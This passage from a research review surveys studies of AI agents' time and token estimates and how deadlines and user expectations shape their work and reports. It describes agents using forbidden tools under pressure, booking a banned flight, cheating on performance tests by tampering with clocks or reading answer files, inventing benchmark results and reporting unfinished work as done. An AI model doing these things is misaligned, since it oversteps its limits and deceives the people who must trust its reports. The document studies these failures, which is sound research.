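In 4,100 further sessions, the researchers varied only the question. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by about 10 percent, which gives a baseline for tests with deadlines. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by about 3 percent.

The estimates depended far more on who was to do the work. Fable and Sol estimated that a human expert would need three to four times as long as they would, and that a "frontier AI agent" would need slightly longer than they would. The gap between their estimates for themselves and for a human grew with the length of the task, from nothing on short tasks to about tenfold on long ones. In an extreme case, Fable estimated that rebuilding the LuaJIT compiler would take itself 480 minutes and a human 240,000. So the agents don't simply report how long the work would take a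 person. But on short tasks, where their errors are largest, their estimates for themselves are close to their estimates for people, and those estimates for themselves would be far too long if an agent works much faster than a person.

Agents judged elapsed time much better than future time if they had something to read it from. After each run, the researchers copied the finished session several times and asked each copy how long the work had taken, giving each one less information than the last. With a tool that returned the elapsed time, the agents were almost always right. With only their ordinary tools, they were off by a few percent, and with no tools, by slightly more. The estimates were much worse when a model read a reconstructed transcript outside its harness, and the errors doubled when the researchers also deleted all mentions of time. Many agents searched their own transcripts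 for clock readings, such as the dates on files.

Transcript length was a good substitute for a clock, correlating at 0.91 with the real running time. The estimates agents made in their original sessions still correlated at 0.4 with the real time after the researchers controlled for length, so the agents were using more than the amount of text.

Reports of remaining work also depend on how much the agent thinks it has achieved. When asked to score their own ProgramBench results out of 100, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 percent on average. Among the newer models, Sol overrated itself by 7 points, while Opus 5 underrated itself by 11 to 15. Both newer models recognized that they had done badly at rebuilding the PHP interpreter, but they still guessed scores of about 70 when the real ones were 7 and 14.5. The older models scored themselves at the end of the task and the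 newer ones in response to a separate question, so Opus 5's low self-scores may come partly from the question. As another commenter noted, asking "how well did you do?" after the work can suggest that something is wrong with it.

The post also examines logs from AI Village, a project in which agents from several developers work together on computers. When an agent had just seen another agent's time estimate, its next estimate was within 2 minutes of that figure, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. One agent reported "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed, a second confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it. This was not a randomized experiment, and copying an estimate is reasonable when the other agent has checked a clock. Still, once one agent has stated a figure, agreement from the others adds little evidence that it is right.

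### Do the two results conflict?

The AgentTime researchers describe the *BAGEN* result as the opposite of theirs. It is opposite in direction, but the two studies measured different things.

One source counted mostly tokens and the other counted minutes. Ignoring time spent waiting for tools, the minutes are the number of tokens divided by the model's speed, so an agent that underestimates its speed can overestimate the minutes even if it underestimates the tokens. For example, a run of 60,000 tokens at 60 tokens a second takes about 17 minutes. An agent that expects 40,000 tokens at 10 tokens a second will predict 67 minutes, underestimating the tokens by a third and overestimating the time fourfold. On ProgramBench, agents spent more than 80 percent of the time generating text, so speed matters a great deal there. The post says that agents tend to underestimate their speed, but its researchers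 have not yet tested whether telling agents their speed improves their forecasts.

The tasks also differ in length. At 60 tokens a second, the whole Sokoban budget lasts about 40 seconds, whereas many AgentTime tasks take minutes or hours. An agent that gives a mid-range estimate for every task will overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, so the mix of tasks can change the average error. Task length alone can't explain why the two studies got different results, because the agents in AgentTime overestimated most on the shortest tasks, while the agents in *BAGEN* underestimated even tiny ones.

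The timing of the question, before the work in one study and during it in the other, explains little of the difference between their results. In a pilot, Lin and colleagues asked for a single estimate at the start of Sokoban and Search-R1 tasks, and all five models underestimated more often than they overestimated.

The difference between tokens and minutes is therefore the most promising explanation, though the studies also used different models. Asking the same agent to estimate both before the same run would test this directly. Until someone does this, it isn't safe to assume that an agent without a deadline will be either optimistic or pessimistic.

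A limit may therefore affect accuracy differently depending on whether it is set in time or tokens. If Sol predicts 70 minutes for a ten-minute job and a 15-minute deadline lowers the estimate to 40, the estimate becomes more accurate. But a tight token budget makes a token estimate less accurate if it lowers one that was already too low.

### Mistaken beliefs about the tokens left

An agent may also be wrong about the limit itself. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, describes what the company Cognition found when it rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around the model. As the model neared its context limit, it began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room. According to Cognition, it consistently underestimated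 how many tokens it had left and gave very precise but wrong figures.

Cognition's remedy works almost like an experiment. Its engineers switched on a mode that allowed a million tokens of context but capped actual use at 200,000, the same as in the standard mode, and the model then worked normally. The change in behaviour therefore seems to have come from the model's estimate of its limit. Cognition's account, as Nolan reports it, doesn't give the size of the errors or the number of unfinished tasks, and the company had tested the model for only a few days when Marcu (2025) introduced the new agent in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*.

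Anthropic's documentation page *Understanding the context window* (October 2025) explains that Sonnet 4.5 was told its total token budget at the start of a conversation and received an update after each tool call, for example that it had used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and had 165,000 remaining. In the larger mode, the stated total was a million, which would explain why Cognition's remedy worked. It is less clear why the model underestimated its remaining tokens when it had been given the number. Out-of-date updates can't be the reason, because an old count would show too many tokens remaining. Anthropic had trained the model to use this information to keep working until the very end, so it did not intend the model to finish early.

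A later engineering post from Anthropic confirms the behaviour, which developers call "context anxiety". Compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, did not stop it in Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers switched to context resets, with written notes to carry the work over. The next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly did not behave this way, and Anthropic found that the resets were no longer needed. For models still affected, Anthropic also suggested telling the model in the prompt that the harness would compact the context automatically, so it should not stop early because of its token budget.

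According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still receive these counts. To show another Claude model a budget, a developer has to set a task budget, the advisory countdown introduced earlier.

That countdown can be too high or too low. If a developer's own software shortens the conversation without passing on the remaining budget, the countdown resets to the full total and shows more tokens than the model has left. A new user request is supposed to start a fresh budget, but the countdown currently still subtracts earlier history that remains in the conversation, so it shows too few. An evaluator should check what number the agent was shown before blaming it for finishing early.

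Anthropic advises developers to first run a representative sample of tasks without a budget, then start with a limit that would cover 99 percent of them. The smallest budget it accepts is 20,000 tokens. It notes that the model thinks less as the budget runs down. A stated budget therefore changes how the model does the work, which may affect how long it takes and how good the result is.

### Stating the deadline

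Most of these tests recorded how long agents work when nobody hurries them. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) examined much shorter deadlines, of the kind automated laboratories impose. Claude models read noisy measurements of a simulated sample and decided whether to accept or reject it. If the answer came late, the system rejected the sample. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting earned nothing, apart from a tiny handling penalty.

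In one part of the study, the models made the same 240 decisions with a deadline of 60 seconds in the prompt and with shorter deadlines of 2.1 or 10 seconds. The researchers then compared how many points the answers would earn if they had to arrive within the shorter deadline.

Stating the shorter deadline made little difference. For Claude Opus 5.5 at 2.1 seconds, it added 0.019 points per decision, with a 95 percent interval from −0.004 to 0.043. Opus could have gained far more by answering faster. On a larger set of decisions with the 60-second prompt, it earned 0.047 points within 2.1 seconds because most of its answers were late, but it would have earned 0.454 if all of them had counted. With the shorter deadline in the prompt, it made the same choice on 97 percent of decisions. Since its choices and score barely changed, it can't have become fast enough on many of the samples worth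 accepting. It may have rejected bad samples faster, but that would earn nothing because the system rejects them anyway.

With reasoning turned on, Claude Haiku 5.5 also earned about the same with either prompt, but it made the same choice under both on only 85 percent of decisions at 2.1 seconds and 83 percent at 10 seconds. Some of these differences are ordinary variation. When Haiku answered the same 240 prompts twice without reasoning, 23 of its answers (about 10 percent) changed.

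Another comparison hints that Haiku does hurry. When each prompt gave the cutoff for a 2.1-second deadline, 54.5 percent of its reasoned answers arrived within 2.1 seconds, compared with 45 percent when the prompts allowed 60 seconds. But the two sets of answers involved different decisions and were collected on different occasions, so the deadline may not explain the difference. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), which a commenter on the AgentTime post mentions, reports that models adapt their behaviour when a prompt expresses urgency.

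In these tests, models without a clock make single decisions that take seconds. The tests measure choices and points rather than estimates or reports. By contrast, an agent with four hours and a terminal can check the time and drop parts of the job. AgentTime describes a planned test of how well agents control their running time, in which they will be asked to work for between a quarter and four times their natural running time, with and without access to a clock.

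## Does a deadline change what agents do and what they say they did?

A deadline could change an agent's actions, its report of them, or both. Suppose the agent migrating the company's database skips the rollback rehearsal to finish by 5 pm. The omission will be visible in the log, but in its final message the agent may admit it, leave it out, or claim that the rollback works.

Most experiments on pressure have measured what agents do, and the main studies of what agents report did not vary a deadline. Much more is therefore known about how agents act under pressure and how they report their work than about how the two are connected.

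### Forbidden tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 979 simulated jobs involving cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies itself, gathers resources or resists removal. In each job, the agent had a safe tool and a harmful one that were supposed to produce the same result. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, with a message attributing it to a fault in the system behind the tool, so the agent could finish the job only by using the forbidden tool.

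Each run began with up to 12 turns without any pressure. If the agent gave up or ran out of turns, it received a message urging it to finish and had another 12 turns. It could receive up to 12 such messages, each stronger than the last, and the senders ranged from automated systems to senior executives. The run ended as soon as the agent used the forbidden tool.

Every message in a run applied the same kind of pressure. Some runs used financial losses, scarce resources, offers of more power, threats to the agent's future or hints that nobody was watching. Others used time pressure, which *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes as urgent deadlines with severe consequences for delay.

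On average, the agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of jobs without pressure and in 46.9 percent by the end of the messages. With time pressure alone, the figure was 46.4 percent. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | No pressure | All kinds of pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
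| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The rates also don't isolate the effect of a deadline. The time messages moved the deadline from more than six months away to less than an hour away, but they also made the consequences of being late worse, offered extra resources and increased how often someone would check on progress.

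The kind of pressure made little difference. Average rates ran from 42.8 percent for offers of power to 49.0 percent for financial losses. Something the messages share may explain why their effects were so similar. Every message again demanded that the agent finish a job the safe tool couldn't finish, and gave it another round in which to use the forbidden tool. The 18.6 percent rate covers a single round, whereas the 46.9 percent rate covers as many as 13. A constant chance of about 3.5 percent of using the forbidden tool in each extra round would be enough to produce the whole increase. The main results include no comparison group that received the same number of neutral messages, such as "please continue".

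The agents were not equally likely to fail at every stage. Averaged across models, 35 percent of failures came before any message, 23 percent after the first message, which was the mildest, and no more than 10 percent after any later one. If growing urgency were the main cause, one might expect more failures towards the end, although the most tempting jobs would have dropped out by then. GPT-4o's failures were spread more evenly, with 8 to 10 percent after each of the fourth to seventh messages. For some models, more than 90 percent of the forbidden calls came immediately after a message. The messages clearly prompted the behaviour, but the experiment can't show whether the agents responded to the urgency or to being asked again.

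Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name also raised the average rate under pressure, from 46.9 to 64.2 percent, even though the instructions still named the tool and described the same harm. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool. More than 99 percent of the time, the models said they were not. An agent can therefore name a risk when asked and still act as if it were absent in the middle of a job. If the company asks whether it is safe to migrate without a rollback rehearsal, a correct "no" is weak evidence that the agent will run the rehearsal.

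### A flight to Tokyo

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, built tasks in which a safety rule conflicted with the goal. In one, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 am under a rule against air travel. It searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and reasoned that the urgency justified booking a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, the agent faced the same obstacle and refused, explaining that no permitted route was available.

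This is a single example, and it doesn't compare two deadlines. The obstacle exists only because of the arrival time, so the deadline presumably stayed in place and only the emphasis on urgency was removed. The distinction is still useful to someone writing instructions, because an agent may treat "arrive by 9 am" and "it is absolutely critical to arrive by 9 am" differently even though both set the same limit.

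Jiang and Tang measured the share of applicable rules that agents followed at each step in travel planning, web browsing, general tool use and a medical scenario. Under high pressure, this share fell from 71 to 55 percent for GPT-4o, from 69 to 47 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 43 to 40 percent for Llama 3 70B. The share of tasks counted as successful rose from 61 to 69 percent for GPT-4o but fell from 66 to 59 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Breaking rules therefore didn't reliably help agents succeed, although Jiang and Tang emphasise the cases where it did.

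The success figures are hard to interpret because an agent could succeed either by breaking a rule to reach the goal or by refusing an impossible task and explaining why. They don't show how much of GPT-4o's increase came from booked flights and how much from honest reports that no permitted route existed.

High pressure also involved more than urgency. In a preliminary test, agents followed fewer rules when runs lasted more than 50 steps or tools sometimes failed, even though the added material contained no deadline. Hiding urgency and failed attempts from the part of the agent that plans the work reduced the decline in rule-following but didn't eliminate it.

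Jiang and Tang had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly each agent's reasoning acknowledged a rule and then argued for an exception. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.6, and GPT-4o itself averaged 4.6. They conclude that small models tend to lose track of rules, while more capable ones argue for exceptions. The scores fit that explanation, but GPT-4o may have recognised its own style of argument more easily, and Jiang and Tang acknowledge this possible bias.

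These justifications come from the agent's reasoning, which the traveller might never see. If the agent repeats its argument in the final message, it has broken the rule but reported the breach faithfully. If it only writes "Your trip to Tokyo is booked", the traveller may not learn of the breach until the airline's ticket arrives. The scores don't distinguish between these two cases.

### Will an agent say that the target is out of reach?

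Some tests give agents a requirement they can't meet, so the correct feasibility report is that the job can't be done. Sehwag and colleagues let agents give up at any time, and the average agent did so in about a fifth of the rounds. GPT-4o gave up in 52 percent of rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5 percent. Each time an agent gave up, it received a new message, and GPT-4o still used the forbidden tool in 46 percent of runs, usually after several rounds without using it. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do if its principal insists.

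In a simpler test, researchers asked agents to write a Python program that would sort up to 10,000 numbers within a set running time. They then shortened the limit until agents could not meet it without cheating. The limit was a performance target for the program, not a deadline for the agent's work.

Four models each had 12 attempts at the impossible versions. GPT-5 mini tried to cheat in all 12, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10, and Llama 4 Maverick in 2. They changed the time limit, stored the sorted lists in advance or tampered with the clock. No model cheated when the target was achievable.

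In 24 of the 34 cases of cheating, the agent admitted in its private notes that it was passing the tests dishonestly. The experiment did not measure what the agents told their users, so it can't show how often they would have reported that the target was impossible. Some prompts also threatened to shut down or restrict the agent, and the original wording encouraged it to consider every option. After the researchers toned down the prompts, Claude Opus 4 cheated only once, in a larger set of runs. The researchers ran each combination of conditions only once per model, so small differences between combinations mean little.

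In a more realistic test, coding agents had to make a dashboard draw its charts in less than 150 milliseconds. Most models met this target about one time in three. Under the instructions, agents could report failure honestly by undoing their changes and leaving the proposal marked as a draft.

In one run with DeepSeek v4 Pro, an overloaded machine produced erratic timings, none below 150 milliseconds. The agent guessed that the program would be fast enough on a quieter machine and submitted its work as finished. When the researchers replayed the end of this run 100 times, the agent invented benchmark results in its description of the work 38 times. An automated reviewer then asked whether the agent had verified the target, and the agent invented measurements in 109 of 691 replies. The replays all started from one unusual run, so they show that the model can misreport feasibility this way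 but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

Another experiment recorded both what the agent did and what it reported. The model gpt-oss-120b had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and 30 percent of the "higher" or "lower" hints were wrong. It could submit −1 if it failed to find the number. In a version that also required a summary of its method, it cheated in 50 of 89 runs, typically by reading the file that contained the answer. In 46 of those 50, the summary described a legitimate search and left out the cheating. Because the limit was 15 guesses in every run, the test doesn't show whether a larger budget would have led to more honest summaries.

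### False claims in everyday work

Agents also misreport their work outside tests designed to elicit misreporting. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, one per session, and compared them with the agents' records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 percent). Of these, 62 contained only one and 57 contained three or more.

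Yang and colleagues categorised a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3 percent overstated success. The share may differ in ordinary reports, because users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong number in a summary.

The largest group within overstated success was 110 claims that understated how much work remained. One agent reported that all changes were in place for a new drop-down menu, although two other forms on the page still used the old text fields. Another merged some code that passed 225 tests, but sent the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

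Agents had often done real work when they made these false claims. In a third case, an agent reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy. A health check had succeeded, but it had tested the old version. A hurried agent might make more such mistakes simply because it does fewer checks, even if it has no wish to please its user.

Correcting a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time. In a tenth of cases, it took more than 32 minutes. Correcting a false report made at 4:45 pm could therefore use up all the time left before a 5 pm deadline. Some of the developers may have mentioned deadlines, but Yang and colleagues did not compare reports written with and without a deadline. The 37 percent is therefore a baseline for coding agents' reports in general and does not measure the effect of deadlines.

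### What reports leave out

A report can contain no false claims and still omit what its reader needs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such omissions in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, using a method called CTXGAP. They had agents work on 37 software problems in four stages: investigating the problem, repairing it, testing the repair and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, a model extracted facts from the complete record of the work and turned them into questions. Another model then tried to answer the same questions from different parts of the record.

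It answered 92.7 percent of 4,799 questions correctly with the complete record, but only 52.0 percent with just the user's instructions and the agent's reports. With everything that had appeared in the terminal window, including command output, it scored 73.6 percent. The agents answered 93.6 percent correctly when questioned directly, so they could usually supply the missing facts if someone knew to ask.

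One omission concerned a serious risk. While repairing the web framework Django, an agent found that on some sites, a user who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of simply being logged out. The conditions that would cause the error were in the full record but not in the agent's progress reports.

The gap also remained after successful work. At the end of 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, readers could answer 57 percent of questions from the reports and 92 percent from the complete record. The agents had already gone through a risk assessment stage, so a failure to ask about risk doesn't explain the omissions.

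The questions came from the complete record, which gives that record an advantage, and a useful report has to leave most details out, so a score of 52 percent doesn't mean that half of every report was missing. Xu and colleagues therefore had two models independently pick the questions that would matter to a supervisor. On the questions that both picked, the reports still supported only 55 percent of the answers, against 91 percent for the complete record. Both the readers and the judges of relevance were models, so human supervisors might find different facts important.

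Agents mentioned many of the missing facts in their reports, but too vaguely to be useful. One human annotator attributed 55 percent of the gap to such cases and 42 percent to facts the agents left out entirely, while a second attributed 59 and 34 percent. For example, an agent might write that it "tested the rollback" without adding that it used a small copy of the database. An evaluator who only checks whether the report mentions the rollback would miss that omission.

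Length explains part of the problem. When a model with access to the complete record rewrote the reports at the same length, readers recovered only about eight points more. A deadline could widen the gap by making reports shorter, but Xu and colleagues did not vary deadlines.

### Deadlines, promises and research conduct

*BazaarBench* (2026) comes closer to testing how pressure affects what agents tell others. It simulates a market in which language-model agents buy and sell second-hand goods. One version added deadlines and targets for the number of transactions to the agents' instructions, but did not ask them to break any rules. Attempts to promise the same item to more than one buyer rose from 71 to 107, and they increased for all five models tested.

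Conflicting promises, such as a seller promising the same lamp to three buyers, rose by 51 percent when the instructions introduced targets and deadlines. Part of the increase came with greater activity, but the number of agreed deals rose by only 32 percent, from 1,457 to 1,921. The share of completed purchases linked to a seller's misconduct also rose, from 14 to 19 percent, though not in the market run with GPT-5.5. Because the instructions introduced the targets and deadlines together, the targets alone may have caused the change.

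*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) puts models in the role of research assistants and asks them multiple-choice questions about research conduct under different levels of pressure. At one level, the head of the project warns that missing tonight's deadline would mean waiting four months for the next chance to submit. This tests honesty under a deadline, but it combines the deadline with the head's authority and the consequences of delay. The model also answers questions about a described situation rather than acting in it, so a good answer shows only that it recognises proper conduct. In the forbidden-tool experiment, recognising a rule did not always mean following it.

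### An experiment that separates the work from the report

Counting false reports under tight and generous deadlines would not show whether a tight deadline makes agents less candid, because the deadline also changes how much they have to disclose. Suppose a migration has ten required steps, and an agent skips one under a generous deadline and four under a tight one. If it has an even chance of disclosing each skipped step under either deadline, the chance that it fails to disclose at least one is 50 percent under the generous deadline and 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent, under the tight one.

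An evaluator can separate a deadline's effect on the work from its effect on the report by changing the deadline between the two. The evaluator could copy finished sessions, as AgentTime did, and tell the agent in some of the copies that the deadline has moved, just before it writes its report. The work would then be identical in each copy.

| Deadline during the work | Deadline when the agent reports | Difference from the first row |
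|---|---|---|
| Generous | Generous | None |
| Generous | Brought forward | Effect of the deadline on the report |
| Tight | Extended | Effect of the changed work |
| Tight | Tight | Both effects together |

Being told that a deadline has changed may itself affect agents, so those whose deadline stays the same should receive a message of similar length confirming it. As in the earlier paired test, the agents should know that the dates are random, and the scope should stay fixed. The evaluator would then count the skipped steps in the log, check each claim in the report against the log, and separately record how much risk and remaining work the agent reports.

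If 37 percent of reports contain an unfaithful claim under a generous deadline, the experiment would need about 380 reports in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 47 percent. Comparing copies of the same session should reduce that number, because differences between jobs would cancel out.

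## Does knowing what the principal hopes to hear change a risk assessment?

A remark such as "this should be low risk" shows an agent which conclusion the principal wants but doesn't give it a number. The remark can lower the probability the agent assigns to a problem, raise the level of risk it will call low, or change only the wording of its report.

It may be reasonable for an agent to lower its risk estimate after hearing its principal's view. Suppose an agent puts the chance of losing data in a migration at 10 percent, then revises it to 4 percent after an engineer who has run ten similar migrations calls it "low risk". The agent has deferred to someone who may know more, and it should give an auditor the same 4 percent figure. A second agent repeats "low risk" because its principal said it, but still believes the chance is 10 percent.

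An evaluator can look for this difference by asking for a probability and a recommendation in separate queries, as *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) did for emergency triage. Suppose losing the data would be k times as bad as delaying a migration that would have gone well. If p is the probability of loss, delay is the better choice when pk > 1 − p, or p > 1/(k + 1). If k is 19, the threshold is 5 percent, so the first agent can recommend going ahead at 4 percent. The second agent's recommendation to go ahead at 10 percent makes sense only if k is below 9. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* similarly infers the ratio of harms that best explains a model's probabilities and decisions.

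Much of what looks like flattery may be excessive deference. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But when the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers switched to the source's more often than the user's. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported agreement with users also made them less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

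### Code described as free of bugs

Security review allows a clean test because researchers can change how they describe the code without changing the code itself. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, gave six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed such vulnerabilities. One prompt was neutral, and another asserted that the code had no vulnerability of the relevant type. The table gives the share of files each model flagged as vulnerable.

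| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral | Vulnerable files, "bug-free" | Fixed files, neutral | Fixed files, "bug-free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

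GPT-4o-mini went from flagging nearly everything to flagging almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 was affected least, and its 6.9-point drop on vulnerable files was not statistically significant. A milder suggestion that the code was secure lowered detection by less than two points for Opus and Sonnet, but by 54 points for Haiku.

The models did poorly even with a neutral prompt. Most flagged fixed files almost as often as vulnerable ones, and even Opus gave the wrong reason for 46 percent of its correct flags. Some flags on fixed files identified other, real bugs. When the prompt called the code bug-free, Sonnet flagged fewer files and missed about a quarter of the vulnerable ones. But it was no worse at telling vulnerable files from fixed ones, since the gap between its flagging rates for the two groups widened from 2 percentage points to 21.

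In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead asked eight models to review code and told them that an automated analysis had marked it safe or vulnerable. On C and C++ code, Llama 3.3's detection rate for real vulnerabilities was 41 percentage points higher after "vulnerable" than after "safe". Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 28 points higher, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was only 4 points higher. GPT 5.2's rate was 9 points lower after "vulnerable", while "safe" hardly affected it.

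A statement about what the principal values had a more consistent effect. In one prompt, Shahriar and colleagues said that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and avoids delays from false alarms. This lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while a warning about the damage from a missed vulnerability barely changed it. GPT 5.2 had resisted the earlier verdict, but its detection rate was 21 points lower with the first statement than with the warning. The first statement made no claim about the code, so deference to a better-informed principal can't easily explain the drop. The models may have treated false alarms as more harmful, which would justify a different recommendation but not a lower estimate of the probability that the code is vulnerable.

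Across all the cues, false alarms rose and fell almost exactly as much as correct detections. Shahriar and colleagues see this as evidence of bias, because closer inspection of sound code shouldn't produce more alarms. But a reviewer who believes that flagged code is more often faulty may reasonably accept weaker signs of a fault, which raises both rates. The labels were uninformative because the same code received both, but the models did not have that information.

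Some cues have no measurable effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a test by Thornton in which adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models, though the test used 100 samples and could have missed a small effect.

### A friend who says it is nothing serious

Prompts can also include reassurance from a third party. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 medical cases and submitted each in 16 versions to OpenAI's consumer health service. Half of the versions included a falsely reassuring or falsely alarming remark, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. Physicians had classified half of the cases as clear, with one correct level of urgency, and the rest as borderline, with two acceptable levels.

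In borderline cases, 32 of 240 recommendations (13.3 percent) shifted when the remarks were included, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3 percent) without them. The published odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between cases. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. Of the 32 shifted recommendations, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

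The remarks had no significant effect in clear cases, but those cases were tested on a different measure, whether the service recommended care that was not urgent enough. The abstract describes the remarks as playing down the symptoms, although the experiment also included false alarms. Of the 40 shifts with or without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care. The results therefore show that a bystander's opinion can change a close decision, but not how far reassurance alone lowers the urgency.

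### Analysts with a preferred result

Data analysis is closer to agents' work, because the model chooses a method, runs it and reports the result. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5) test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent analysed the same data in 20 independent runs.

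Giving the agents a researcher's anti-immigration view changed the methods they chose, but not their overall estimates or verdicts. However, an explicit instruction to look for supporting results raised the share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10 to 90 percent, while the distribution of its estimates hardly changed. Under that instruction, Claude Code left out its rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant, rather than loosening it.

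Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, did find that the reported estimates shifted. They created data on 50 hospitals in which mergers raised prices in three departments, and the average increase across all departments gradually reached about 4 percent. Fourteen models received requests that either neutrally asked them to determine the effect or began with "I want to show" that prices had risen or that they had not. Most models answered each version 30 times.

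The strongest models tended to shift their estimates towards what the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller price increases when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Allen and Peterson conclude that more accurate models are often more susceptible to this. Their conclusion may partly reflect how they measure the effect, as the proportion by which a model's neutral estimate falls, because a weak model that finds no increase under the neutral request has no estimated increase to reduce.

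The two experiments may be compatible. Alizadeh and colleagues examined every estimate an agent produced, and Claude Code averaged 53 per run. Allen and Peterson recorded the estimates in the final response and counted a conclusion of "no effect" as zero. An agent could therefore run much the same analyses for either principal but report a different result. The requests also ended with an instruction to use the data "to show this effect", which is stronger than expressing a hope.

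A request for criticism can also distort a report. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of four kinds of result and asked for a neutral, honest, harshly critical or strongly favourable reading, 30 times for each combination. Another model judged whether each reading misrepresented the data. When the effect was genuine, 97 percent of the harshly critical readings misrepresented the data, compared with none of the neutral ones. The model treated the effect as untrustworthy rather than denying it. A principal who demands the worst case may therefore get an exaggerated account of the risk.

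The model rarely reached the conclusion the user wanted. When a well-powered study had found no effect, none of the 30 responses misrepresented the result, though 90 percent departed from a neutral tone. When the study was too small to settle the question, all 30 were judged to misrepresent the result, mostly because they were too certain that there was no effect. These figures come from only one summary for each of four kinds of result, so they may not hold for other texts.

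The wording of a request can also determine whether an agent recognises it as improper. According to Balani and Panda, Asher and colleagues found that two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results on the grounds of scientific misconduct, but searched for such results when the prompt described the search as reporting uncertainty. In commercial product tests, *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that experimenters wanted positive results and that an agent sometimes obliged, for instance by recommending that they remove unfavourable days.

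Current agents still select which results to report. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54 percent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88 percent. A single test chosen in advance would be significant 5 percent of the time. The excess comes from searching the data. An agent might also do this after a neutral request, so the excess doesn't measure the effect of the word "compelling" alone.

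### Judges that see an earlier score

An earlier score can set an expectation even if its exact value doesn't matter. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. One prompt contained no history, a second described the text as a revision, and a third added an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was random but always below the pass mark, so it implied the text had failed before.

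The full history lowered the ratings of seven models, but not those of Llama 3.1 8B. The drop for Llama 3.3 70B was only 0.03 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points.

Two smaller tests with GPT-4.1 partly separate the effect of seeing the earlier result from the effect of being told that the work was a revision. One used a single creative-writing task. The other used 222 messages that an earlier classifier had mislabelled, and its full history included the wrong label instead of a score.

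| GPT-4.1 test | No history | Described as a revision | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the writing task | 5.00 | 4.80 | 4.36 |
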